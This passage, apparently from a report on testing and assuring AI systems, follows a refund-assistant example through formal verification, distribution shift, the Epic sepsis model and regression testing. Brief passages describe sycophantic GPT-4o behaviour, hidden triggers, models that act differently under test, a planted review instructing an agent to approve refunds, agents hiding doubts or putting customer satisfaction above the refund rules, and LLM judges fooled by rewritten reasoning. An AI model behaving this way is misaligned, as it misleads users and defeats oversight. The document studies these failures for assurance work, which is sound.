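| Sorts sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | Every point in a region around one sentence's rewordings gets the same label |
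| Estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | Limited changes in sensor readings keep the estimate within bounds |
| Labels small pictures, using the transformer design found in language models | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of its range |
| Labels photographs | 138 million | The label stays the same when anything from one pixel to the whole image changes slightly |

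The last row shows that network size alone predicts the difficulty of verification poorly. A large network may be easier to verify when only one input pixel can change than a small network when the whole input can vary. The transformers in the fourth row had only two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component to make verification easier.

Most of these properties concern small changes to one known input. Proving them does not show that the original label was right, and even this limited guarantee is often unavailable. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained to resist small changes. It labels 83.5% of test images correctly, but a verifier could prove for only 66.0% that the label stays correct when each pixel value changes by up to 2/255. For another 6.6%, the verifier reached no result within 1,000 seconds.

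The sentence classifier is the closest of these to the refund assistant. It is meant to help a chatbot recognise when someone asks whether it is human or asks for potentially dangerous medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, the designers reduce the list to 30 numbers, and the small network classifies it. Each list can be treated as a point in space, so the designers reworded each sentence in many ways and drew a box around the resulting points. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that no tester tried. But it does not cover the language model, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

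Verifiers are programs and have faults of their own. In the competition's main track, 8 of the 13 verifiers returned at least one result that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such result, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. A false proof is hard to notice because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and depend on another verifier to find a counterexample. They therefore include some problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples. In the longer term, they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

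### What remains out of reach for language models

A refund assistant has to handle any message a customer might write. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that sees only inputs and outputs cannot feasibly prove a property for all texts up to some length, because in the worst case it has to try nearly every text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ messages of 20 tokens. The researchers conclude that practical verification needs a set of inputs with a structure that a program can exploit, such as a fixed grammar.

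A verifier that looks inside the model can do better, but not yet by enough. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) carried bounds through GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model from 2019, and believe they were the first to verify one of this size end to end. They allowed changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the model, but only by 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the result covered no other message of the same length. For a customer's message, a result of this kind would not cover changing "kettle" to "toaster".

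The end-to-end results also depend partly on sampling. Zhang and colleagues estimated one source of error from samples and multiplied the estimate by a safety factor, because the fully proved bound was much looser. They searched 450 cases for counterexamples and found none, which is good evidence but not a proof. A 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 took about 45 minutes per example.

Wadhwa and colleagues made more progress by holding the message constant and studying the possible replies to it. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Their program, BEAVER, builds a tree of possible replies and always extends the most probable unfinished branch. When a reply is complete, a fixed check marks it as acceptable or not.

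Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a clearance kettle that is excluded from refunds, and the check is that the reply doesn't call the payment function. After some time, BEAVER might have found acceptable replies with a total probability of 0.990 and unacceptable ones totaling 0.003. The remaining 0.007 belongs to branches it has not finished. The probability of a wrong call is therefore between 0.3% and 1%. The retailer can stop there, because even the lower figure is above 1 in 1,000.

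Wadhwa and colleagues tested BEAVER on models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, far larger than GPT-2. With the same amount of computation or less, it identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method based on sampling replies. But each result covers one prompt and one reply, while a refund case may need several replies, each to a prompt that contains new information from the order system. The researchers used a random sample of prompts to draw conclusions about a larger set, so the statistical questions from the previous section apply here too. BEAVER also needs the model's token probabilities, so the retailer would depend on the model's provider to run it.

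### Where proofs leave gaps

Even a correct proof about a network may not apply to the copy in use. Many proofs treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the hardware and the order of the calculations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect these details and change their output accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. An ordinary network is unlikely to do this by accident, but a buyer who doesn't trust the supplier cannot rule it out from the proof alone.

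The best evidence of where verified systems fail comes from conventional software, because researchers have verified much larger conventional programs, including an operating-system kernel and a compiler. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for faults in three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system stores copies of data on several computers and has to keep them consistent when messages go missing or a computer crashes. The researchers read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and checked for faults known from other systems.

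They found 16 faults:

| Where the fault was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make the tool accept an incorrect program |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

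In one system, the proof assumed a reliable network, but the connecting code sent messages that could arrive twice or not at all. When an old update arrived a second time, the server applied it again and overwrote newer data. In another system, a client could hide a command inside an ordinary request, and other requests then returned the wrong values. The refund assistant has similar weak points. If the payment company receives the same instruction twice and pays twice, the customer gets too much money even though R never exceeds P.

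The last row is strong evidence for proof. The researchers searched specifically for faults in the protocols, which are hard to get right, and found none, whereas mature systems without proofs had many. The study covered only three research prototypes, and other faults may have escaped notice. But the faults it found were concentrated in connecting parts of a few hundred lines each, so testers have little code to examine. The researchers' testing tool for these parts could detect 13 of the 16 faults.

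The retailer should therefore ask for the assumptions as well as the proof, and test each assumption. Testers could send the same payment instruction twice, cut the connection halfway through a call, and start two refunds for one order at the same time. Some assumptions may become false later, for example if another department starts issuing refunds through its own program.

### Putting proofs at the centre of AI assurance

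Some researchers want proofs to cover the effects of AI systems on the world, as well as their code. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that a safety guarantee should have three parts. A world model, which need not be machine-learned, is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

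Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the weaknesses of testing. Testers may miss a serious failure, and an adversary may be better at finding it. OpenAI had its ChatGPT model evaluated for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release. Someone could plant a hidden trigger that is practically impossible to detect from outside. A capable system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. They also expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, which earlier tests could not represent.

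Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years. Engineers later developed a deeper theory of structures, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple's group thinks that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI should likewise have to give quantitative grounds for confidence before release. The comparison supports the value of theory, but a bridge faces loads and weather that engineers can measure, while an AI system may face people trying to defeat it.

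A proof of correctness relies on a world model that is itself unproved. A proof that a robot never hits anyone cannot be relied on if the world model leaves out children who run from behind parked cars. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) supports the use of explicit world models but advises engineers not to treat them as unquestionable truth, because sensors are noisy, parts of a scene are hidden, and the match between symbols such as "pedestrian" and the physical world is often incomplete.

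Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate much of this. Their world model has to cover only the effects that matter to the specification and should err on the side of caution where possible. It may also consist of several competing descriptions and allow for uncertainty about which is right. Testing also rests on strong assumptions about the world, and an explicit world model at least gives critics something to examine and correct.

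The reply works best where software can remain useful under cautious assumptions. For the refund assistant, a cautious description of the payment system might assume that any instruction can arrive twice, and engineers could design the code to handle duplicates. A cautious description of customers would have to assume that anyone may lie about a broken kettle and fake the photograph. Under that assumption, unless someone inspects the kettle, the only assistant that provably never pays a false claim is one that pays no damage claims. To prove anything more useful, the retailer would need to know how often customers lie, and it can learn that only from data.

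Zheng and colleagues prefer to leave the large model unproved and concentrate on the surrounding parts and connections for which engineers can define "correct". Their group includes Taylor Johnson, one of the organisers of the verification competition. Their position overlaps with that of Dalrymple and colleagues, who want a guarantee for the whole system, including any ordinary software that restrains the AI. If an unproved language model can make payments, for example, a proved limit on those payments could satisfy both groups. They disagree more about open-ended tasks, where the guarantee would require a specification and a world model that nobody yet knows how to write.

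## Whether the evidence holds when conditions change

Test results, like proofs, depend on assumptions that may later become false. The 2,995 correct requests supported the retailer's claim only on the assumption that future requests would resemble the tested ones. A shift is a difference between the conditions in which evidence was gathered and those in which the application now runs, and it can make a claim false even if nobody has changed the software.

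### Kinds of shift

| What changes | Refund example | Effect on the old test results |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Customers start sending voice messages, which arrive as rough transcripts | The tests contained nothing like them |
| Mix of cases | After Christmas, more requests involve gifts or several orders | Results for each kind of request may still hold, but the average does not |
| Relation between input and right answer | Photographs of cracked kettles used to be genuine, but many are now computer-generated | The answer key is wrong for new requests that look the same as old ones |
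| User behaviour | Customers read online that mentioning an injury speeds up approval | The test customers did not know how to influence the assistant |
| Tools or rules | The order system starts recording prices without tax, or the returns period falls from 30 days to 14 | Results that depended on the old tool or rule no longer apply |

Each kind of shift calls for a different response. If only the mix of requests has changed, the retailer may be able to calculate the new failure rate from old results. New inputs require new test cases. A change in the right answer for a given input is especially hard to notice, because the requests look familiar and the assistant handles them as it always did. For example, the retailer might discover the fake photographs only by asking customers to return their kettles.

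The retailer's written claim ends early if anyone changes the configuration or the refund rules, and its dates exclude the returns that follow Christmas. But it does not specify how difficult the requests will be, and their difficulty alone can make the claim true or false.

### A change in the mix of requests

Suppose the assistant makes a wrong payment on 0.02% of simple requests, such as those about one broken item, and on 0.5% of complex ones, such as those about part of a discounted order. If 90% of requests are simple, the overall failure rate is

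0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.068%

This is within the limit of 0.1% and means about 20 wrong payments in three months. If the share of simple requests falls to 70%, the rate becomes

0.7 × 0.02% + 0.3 × 0.5% = 0.164%

The shop would then make about 49 wrong payments in three months and the claim would be false, even though the assistant handles each kind of request as well as before. With these failure rates, the claim is true only while less than one-sixth of requests are complex.

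An improvement elsewhere could cause such a change. If the shop adds a button that refunds simple returns automatically, customers will no longer write to the assistant about them, and a larger share of its requests will be complex.

A random sample of 3,000 current requests gives little warning because only about 300 would be complex. Even if the assistant handled all 300 correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate for complex requests would be about 1%. If the retailer instead tested 3,000 requests of each kind and found no wrong payments, it could support the claim for any mix of the two, because any weighted average of two rates below 0.1% is also below 0.1%. This assistant would almost certainly fail that test, since it would make about 15 wrong payments on the complex requests. The retailer could then limit the claim to simple requests and send the complex ones to clerks.

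### Models that agree in tests and differ elsewhere

Suppose two assistants get the same score on the retailer's test. One uses the purchase date from the order record, and the other uses whatever date the customer gives. Every customer in the test gave the right date, so the score doesn't reveal this difference. The difference would matter if customers misremembered dates or lied about them.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that perform equally well on held-out data (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). If the models work in different ways, some may perform much better than others under new conditions, and the developer cannot tell from the held-out score whether training has produced one of the better ones.

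Underspecification differs from a fault that the training data encourage. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped it predict the labels in its training data, so another model trained the same way would probably learn to use them too. With underspecification, a second model might have a different fault or none.

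To look for the problem, the researchers trained the same system several times, changing only an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting values and other random steps in training. The copies performed about equally well on ordinary held-out data but differed on tests for particular weaknesses. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

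Their study predates current language models, but more recent work suggests the same. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that separately trained copies of a model gave to the next word. Late in training, copies of the larger models moved back towards agreement with each other, but copies of the smaller ones never did. Copies agreed more reliably on frequent words than on rare ones. Word probabilities are only indirectly related to refund decisions, but the finding suggests that similar models may differ most on unusual requests.

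*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes tuning a 35-billion-parameter language model to reason in Greek, three times with different seeds. Two copies averaged 76.2 and 76.4, but one failed to give its answer in the requested form 10% of the time and the other 3%. The third averaged 68.7 and failed to do so 41% of the time. All three reasoned in Greek every time. Three copies are too few to estimate how much results usually vary between seeds. If an assistant had the same fault, the surrounding code might be unable to read its decision.

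Differences between copies matter to the retailer when it compares suppliers with equal scores, or when a provider replaces the model with a retrained one. They do not themselves cause errors in its shop, because it will use one fixed model.

### The Epic sepsis model

A model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients is one of the best-documented cases of a model performing worse than its developer reported. Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages organs, and early treatment can save lives. The software company Epic Systems released the model in 2018. It estimates each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

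Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019, and measured 0.63.

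Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold Wong, Otles and colleagues studied, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about 1 in 8 patients with an alert had sepsis. Clinicians had often acted already, and the model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute, study co-author Karandeep Singh traces the gap to differing definitions of sepsis, so different patients alone don't explain it. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well by that standard by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan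 researchers used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded scores from after clinicians had intervened. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that was less meaningful to hospitals and patients.

Outside tests of this first version produced values from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems that had tuned it this way (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The first version also scored these patients in the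 background.

| Result for the second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of the cases studied | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients above the threshold who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out because the model had no usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

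The second version's scores compared well with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. They were also higher at every site than those of the first version, whose scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a hospital could not safely use another hospital's settings. At Michigan, for example, Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than the intended 60% of cases.

The mix of patients probably explains some of the variation. The model appears to be better at recognising sepsis already present on arrival than sepsis that develops in hospital, although four sites are too few to rule out other causes. The 60% also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available to the model. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so the threshold caught about 42% of all cases (0.60 × 0.70).

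Wong, Currey and colleagues collected data at each site for the first two to 17 months after it installed the new version, so their results show little about how the model will perform after several years. Alerts may also have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. A large effect of this kind is less likely because the rate of sepsis did not change after installation.

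The researchers recommend that every hospital test the model locally. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Stress tests and simulated customers

A stress test gives software inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types. A stratified test reports results separately for different groups, such as customers who write fluent English and those who do not. A shifted test changes the whole set of cases in a specified way, for example by adding typing errors to every message. A contrastive test changes one detail of a case and compares the results before and after.

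A contrastive test could distinguish the two assistants that got their purchase dates from different places. The tester would change only the date in the customer's message and check whether the decision changed. The tester doesn't need an answer key, only to know whether the change should matter. The tester should also rerun the original request, since an erratic assistant might change its decision even when the request stays the same. Richard and colleagues point out that agents complicate this test because they choose what to look up. If a new date leads the assistant to read a different order record, either the date or the record could have caused the new decision.

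Stress tests are good evidence of weaknesses, but they don't measure how often the software will fail in use. If 5 of 100 deliberately confusing requests lead to wrong payments, the retailer's overall failure rate will not necessarily be 5%, because the tester decided how many confusing requests to include. To estimate their effect, the retailer would need to know how common such requests are. If 1 real request in 50 is equally confusing, these requests would add about 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate (0.05 × 0.02), which is the retailer's entire limit.

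Makers of physical products can sometimes estimate a component's normal life by running it at high temperature, so that it wears out in weeks instead of years, and then applying a known relation between heat and wear. Pan, Hong and Xie adapt such accelerated tests to AI by altering queries and injecting errors, but they say engineers must reinterpret what counts as stress. The retailer has no formula for converting failures on misspelt messages into wrong payments per month.

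Simulated customers let a tester try thousands of variations cheaply. If one of them obtains a wrong payment, staff can check whether a real customer could do the same, so the simulation can be useful even if it is unrealistic. Estimating the failure rate, however, requires a realistic simulation. A language model playing the customers may write more clearly than real people, or in a style that the assistant handles well. The retailer can compare simulated and real results for the kinds of request it already receives. Close agreement would be some reason to trust the simulator on similar requests, but not on kinds the retailer has never received.

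### Carrying a good record into a new use

The supplier may say such tests are unnecessary because its assistant has already handled two million refunds at other shops. Engineers call this a proven-in-use argument. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) examines such arguments under IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems. Ladkin and Littlewood report that many developers would like to simply "put in the numbers" from past operation and conclude that their software is reliable enough.

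In Ladkin and Littlewood's main example, a client wants to use an existing operating system in a safety-critical product and has logs of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. Only 30 million such hours are needed to claim, with 95% confidence, less than 1 failure in 10 million hours. But Ladkin and Littlewood say that this figure applies only if the distribution of inputs in the new use is identical to that in the old use, and "not merely similar". For an operating system, one input is everything it receives between starting up and shutting down, including the timing. Such a sequence is unlikely to recur exactly, and they cannot see how anyone could show in practice that the distributions match.

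A small difference between the new use and the supplier's record can matter. For example, some software has a maintenance mode that is switched on by a particular combination of inputs and stops the software from doing its normal job. The supplier's record would usually leave out maintenance sessions because they seem irrelevant. If the new use occasionally produces that combination by accident, the software will keep failing, even though all the other inputs match the record.

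A record can also depend on a condition that nobody has noticed. The developer of one moderately critical program assured its assessors that the program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Taken literally, the requirement for identical inputs would rule out nearly all past experience, because no two months are the same even at one shop. A worst-case calculation shows how much difference the retailer could accept. Let f be the highest failure rate that the supplier's record supports, and let s be the share of requests at the new shop that are of a kind missing from the record. If all of those fail,

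new failure rate = (1 − s)f + s

Suppose the record supports a failure rate of 0.05%. To stay within the retailer's limit of 0.1%, s can then be at most about 0.05%, or 1 request in 2,000, if every unfamiliar request fails. Some would probably succeed, but the retailer needs other evidence before it assumes a lower failure rate for them. A limit of 1 in 10 million would allow almost no unfamiliar requests, which is why Ladkin and Littlewood are so strict about critical software.

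Pan, Hong and Xie state a looser condition for AI systems, that evidence remains valid only while the operating conditions are "materially unchanged". Someone then has to justify treating each difference as immaterial. A new shop logo probably won't affect refunds, but a returns period of 14 days instead of 30 clearly will.

Ladkin and Littlewood also require that the record include every failure, that the failure rate be constant, and that the software start each use in the same state or behave as if it did. A record of two million refunds without complaints would not meet the first condition, since overpaid customers rarely complain. Switching off the assistant's memory helps meet the third. They also require that the same input always produce the same output, which a language model usually cannot guarantee. The statistics can still be valid if the chance of failure stays constant and the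 result of one request does not affect the next.

The retailer should therefore ask the supplier for results broken down by kind of request, since a single total for all shops is of little use. The results should come with checked payment records and the configuration used. The retailer may be able to apply some of the results to similar requests in its own shop.

### Eight assumptions behind established tests

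Ladkin and Littlewood's examples involve conventional software. To find out which assumptions cause problems for agents, Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 military testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO. They identified eight assumptions that the practices make about the system under test, all of which hold less well for agents.

| Assumption | How agents weaken it | Refund example |
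|---|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | What matters is a sequence of steps, and similar requests can lead to different sequences | Two requests about broken kettles lead to different checks |
| Testers know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses what to read, and the text it finds may contain instructions | A product review tells the assistant to approve every refund |
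| The system's connections are fixed | The agent may gain tools or helpers after testing | Staff connect a tool that issues vouchers |
| Repeated runs are independent samples of stable behaviour | An early variation affects every later step | The assistant misreads an order and then searches the wrong rules |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour without a new version | A saved note about a mistaken refund becomes a precedent |
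| The goal is fixed | The agent divides its task into smaller goals and changes their order | It starts putting a satisfied customer ahead of the refund rules |
| A component works in the full system as it did alone | One agent's output becomes another's input | A photo-checking agent passes on "damage confirmed" without mentioning its doubts |
| A person can supervise the system | The agent works faster than people can follow, and approval becomes routine | A clerk approves hundreds of payments an hour without reading them |

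Richard and colleagues inferred most of these weaknesses from descriptions of agents and testing methods. They ran no experiments, and they note that classified or informal practice may already address some of the problems. They do cite experiments on particular points. In one, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. This supports their warning that results from testing components separately may not apply to the whole system.

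A designer can restore some of the assumptions by restricting the agent. The retailer's claim already specifies that memory is off and the list of tools is fixed, and the retailer can also use one agent instead of several. In one of the military scenarios that Richard and colleagues describe, an agent has to maintain a picture of ships at sea from one watch to the next, so freezing its memory would defeat its purpose. The refund assistant would lose much less from that restriction. Even with all these restrictions, it would still take different paths on similar requests and read whatever customers send.

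### Narrower claims that remain possible

Richard and colleagues derive ten narrower claims from the first seven assumptions. They consider four kinds supportable if the testing methods mature.

One claim is that an agent is suitable for a limited role in stated conditions. Makers of self-driving cars similarly specify the roads, weather and speeds their cars can handle. Richard and colleagues expect this to be harder in war because an enemy tries to create situations outside the specification. Thieves create a milder version of the same problem for the refund assistant.

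A tester can claim to recognise an unsafe sequence of steps even when the final result looks right, such as a correct refund issued without an identity check. Reading every sequence takes a lot of work, so testers often use a language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues cite research in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised such judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They recommend using these judges to find cases for people to examine, not to certify a system.

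Developers may also be able to claim that software checks every high-consequence action against precise rules before the action takes effect. This works for a rule such as "refunds for an order never exceed the price paid", but not for a broad goal such as treating customers fairly.

The last of the four is that an agent's behaviour varies between runs only within a stated range. Testers can measure this variation by repeating runs. Without that measurement, a supplier could mistake chance variation for an improvement. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, seven of which reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

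The remaining six claims concern tracing and correcting changes in an agent's behaviour and testing groups of agents. Richard and colleagues do not derive a claim about human supervision, because evidence for one would have to come from studying the people involved as well as the software.

### Mapping where the evidence applies

The retailer can work out which conditions its evidence covers in four steps. The first is to list everything the test results might depend on, including the language, the type and price of the goods, the payment method, the season, the data sources and the refund rules. The list should include conditions that seem irrelevant, because the developers in the GPS example would have thought satellite signals irrelevant and left them out.

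Next, it tests combinations of these conditions. Five conditions with four possible values each produce 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen cases can include every pair of values. Testing these cases is an efficient way to find faults that depend on one or two conditions. It may miss a fault that needs three, and Richard and colleagues warn that nobody has established that failures in agents usually depend on so few conditions. Because customers will not know what the claim excludes, the retailer should also test some requests outside its operating conditions, such as a message in French, to see whether the assistant passes them to a clerk or guesses.

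The retailer then estimates a failure rate for each important group of requests. It should choose the groups before seeing the results and keep them few enough for each to contain a useful number of cases. The results might look like this:

| Group | Share of requests | Requests tested | Wrong payments | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One item from one order | 80% | 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
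| Part of a discounted order | 13% | 3,000 | 1 | 0.16% |
| Goods bought with a gift card | 5% | 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Gifts returned by the recipient | 2% | 0 | Not tested | No evidence |

Finally, it marks the groups for which it has little or no evidence. The test found no failures among gift-card purchases, but it included so few of them that their failure rate could still be ten times the limit. Returned gifts are only 2% of requests, or 200 a month, but if the assistant got all of them wrong, they alone would cause 20 times as many wrong payments as the claim allows.

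Until someone tests the software on gift returns, the retailer can exclude them from the claim and send them to clerks. This only works if the software can recognise them. A customer may not mention that someone else bought the item, so ordinary code would have to compare the customer's name with the buyer's before the model receives the request.

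## What old evidence is worth after the software changes

The retailer's table of tested groups describes one configuration of the assistant. If the supplier edits the assistant's instructions the next day, the customers and the refund rules stay the same, but the results describe software that is no longer in use, and the written claim does not cover the edited version. The evidence behind the claim may still be useful, and collecting all of it again after every edit would be expensive.

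### Changes that make a new configuration

| Change | In the refund assistant | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | The provider replaces the model behind the same name | The provider, which may not announce it |
| Retraining | The supplier trains the model further on the shop's past decisions | The supplier |
| Edited instructions | Someone adds a sentence about sale items | Whoever made the edit |
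| New tool | The assistant can now issue vouchers | The supplier and the retailer |
| New data source | The assistant starts to read product reviews | The supplier and perhaps the retailer |
| Different settings or servers | The supplier lowers the effort setting to save money | The supplier or the provider |
| Accumulated memory | The assistant saves notes on thousands of customers | Possibly nobody |

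In conventional software, a programmer can often trace which functions use a changed line and rerun the tests for those functions. A model's instructions can't be isolated in this way, because the model processes all of them with every request, and any word in them can alter the probability of any word in the reply. For example, if a developer tells an assistant to be brief in order to improve its tone, the change could also stop it from asking which of two kettles arrived broken, and it might then refund the wrong one.

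Retraining can have even wider effects, because the model uses the same adjustable values for every request. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues warn in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that developers may be unable to predict how even small changes in the data will affect a model.

An agent with memory can change under the same version number because its saved notes alter later decisions. A team that tests only new releases will miss the change. The retailer avoided this problem by switching memory off. Had it kept memory on, it could have tested the assistant with a dated copy of the memory and set a date on which the results expire. Richard and colleagues recommend such expiry conditions, with a named owner for the remaining uncertainty.

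### Updates that passed their tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised a problem. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

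According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had research under way on related problems, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because the user trial was favourable, and later called this the wrong decision.

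OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes had each looked beneficial but combined badly. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was a poor test of a model trained to win approval. A refund assistant with this fault would probably score well for customer satisfaction, because customers like receiving refunds.

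Answers can also get worse while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of that model's requests from 5 August. A routine change in how the company spread its traffic made the fault more common from 29 August, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the fault affected some users much more than others.

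The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third could remove the most probable next token from consideration. Engineers had exposed it by deleting an old workaround they thought they no longer needed.

Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and releases to small groups of users. Its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Users' reports were also confusing, because each fault affected different models and platforms at different rates. Users began complaining in early August, but the company did not start investigating until late August. It then planned to run quality tests continuously on the live systems, because a test on a separate server cannot detect live requests going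 to the wrong place.

A similar episode followed in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the software around the model. Customers who called the models directly were unaffected.

The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default effort setting. Anthropic's tests had shown a slight loss of quality, which the company accepted in return for faster replies. Users disagreed, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. The tests had detected the effect, but the company misjudged what its users wanted.

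On 26 March, Anthropic released code meant to discard the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made it discard reasoning on every later turn too, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the company's own sessions. A refund assistant could have a similar fault that appears only when a customer replies the next day, and a test that runs each conversation without pauses would miss it.

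The third change was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no drop in performance. After the complaints, engineers removed instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, four days after releasing it.

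Both companies chose what to disclose, so these accounts may leave out causes that reflect worse on them. The accounts do show how much the companies depended on complaints, which the retailer could not rely on to reveal overpayments.

### What a regression test can detect

A regression test reruns old cases to check whether a new version does worse. Suppose an update doubles the refund assistant's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, or from 10 wrong payments a month to 20. If the supplier reruns a suite of 500 cases, the new version has a 0.37 (0.998⁵⁰⁰) chance of passing them all, compared with only 0.61 for the old version. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that the failure rate has not doubled.

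The number of cases needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, n is about 23,500. The old version would make about 24 wrong payments in such a test and the new one about 47. The two tests together would use as many requests as the shop receives in nearly five months.

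Detecting larger differences takes fewer cases, but still more than many test suites contain. If Anthropic's 3% drop was a fall from 70% to 67%, for example, detecting it reliably would take about 3,800 cases per version. The benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used were far smaller.

The retailer may only need to know whether the new version meets the claim, not whether the failure rate has doubled. The test of 2,995 requests without a wrong payment checks this directly. A version that fails on 0.2% of requests would have about a 1 in 400 chance of passing. Because the test also rejects many acceptable versions, it requires less testing than checking for a doubled rate only if the assistant's failure rate is far below the limit.

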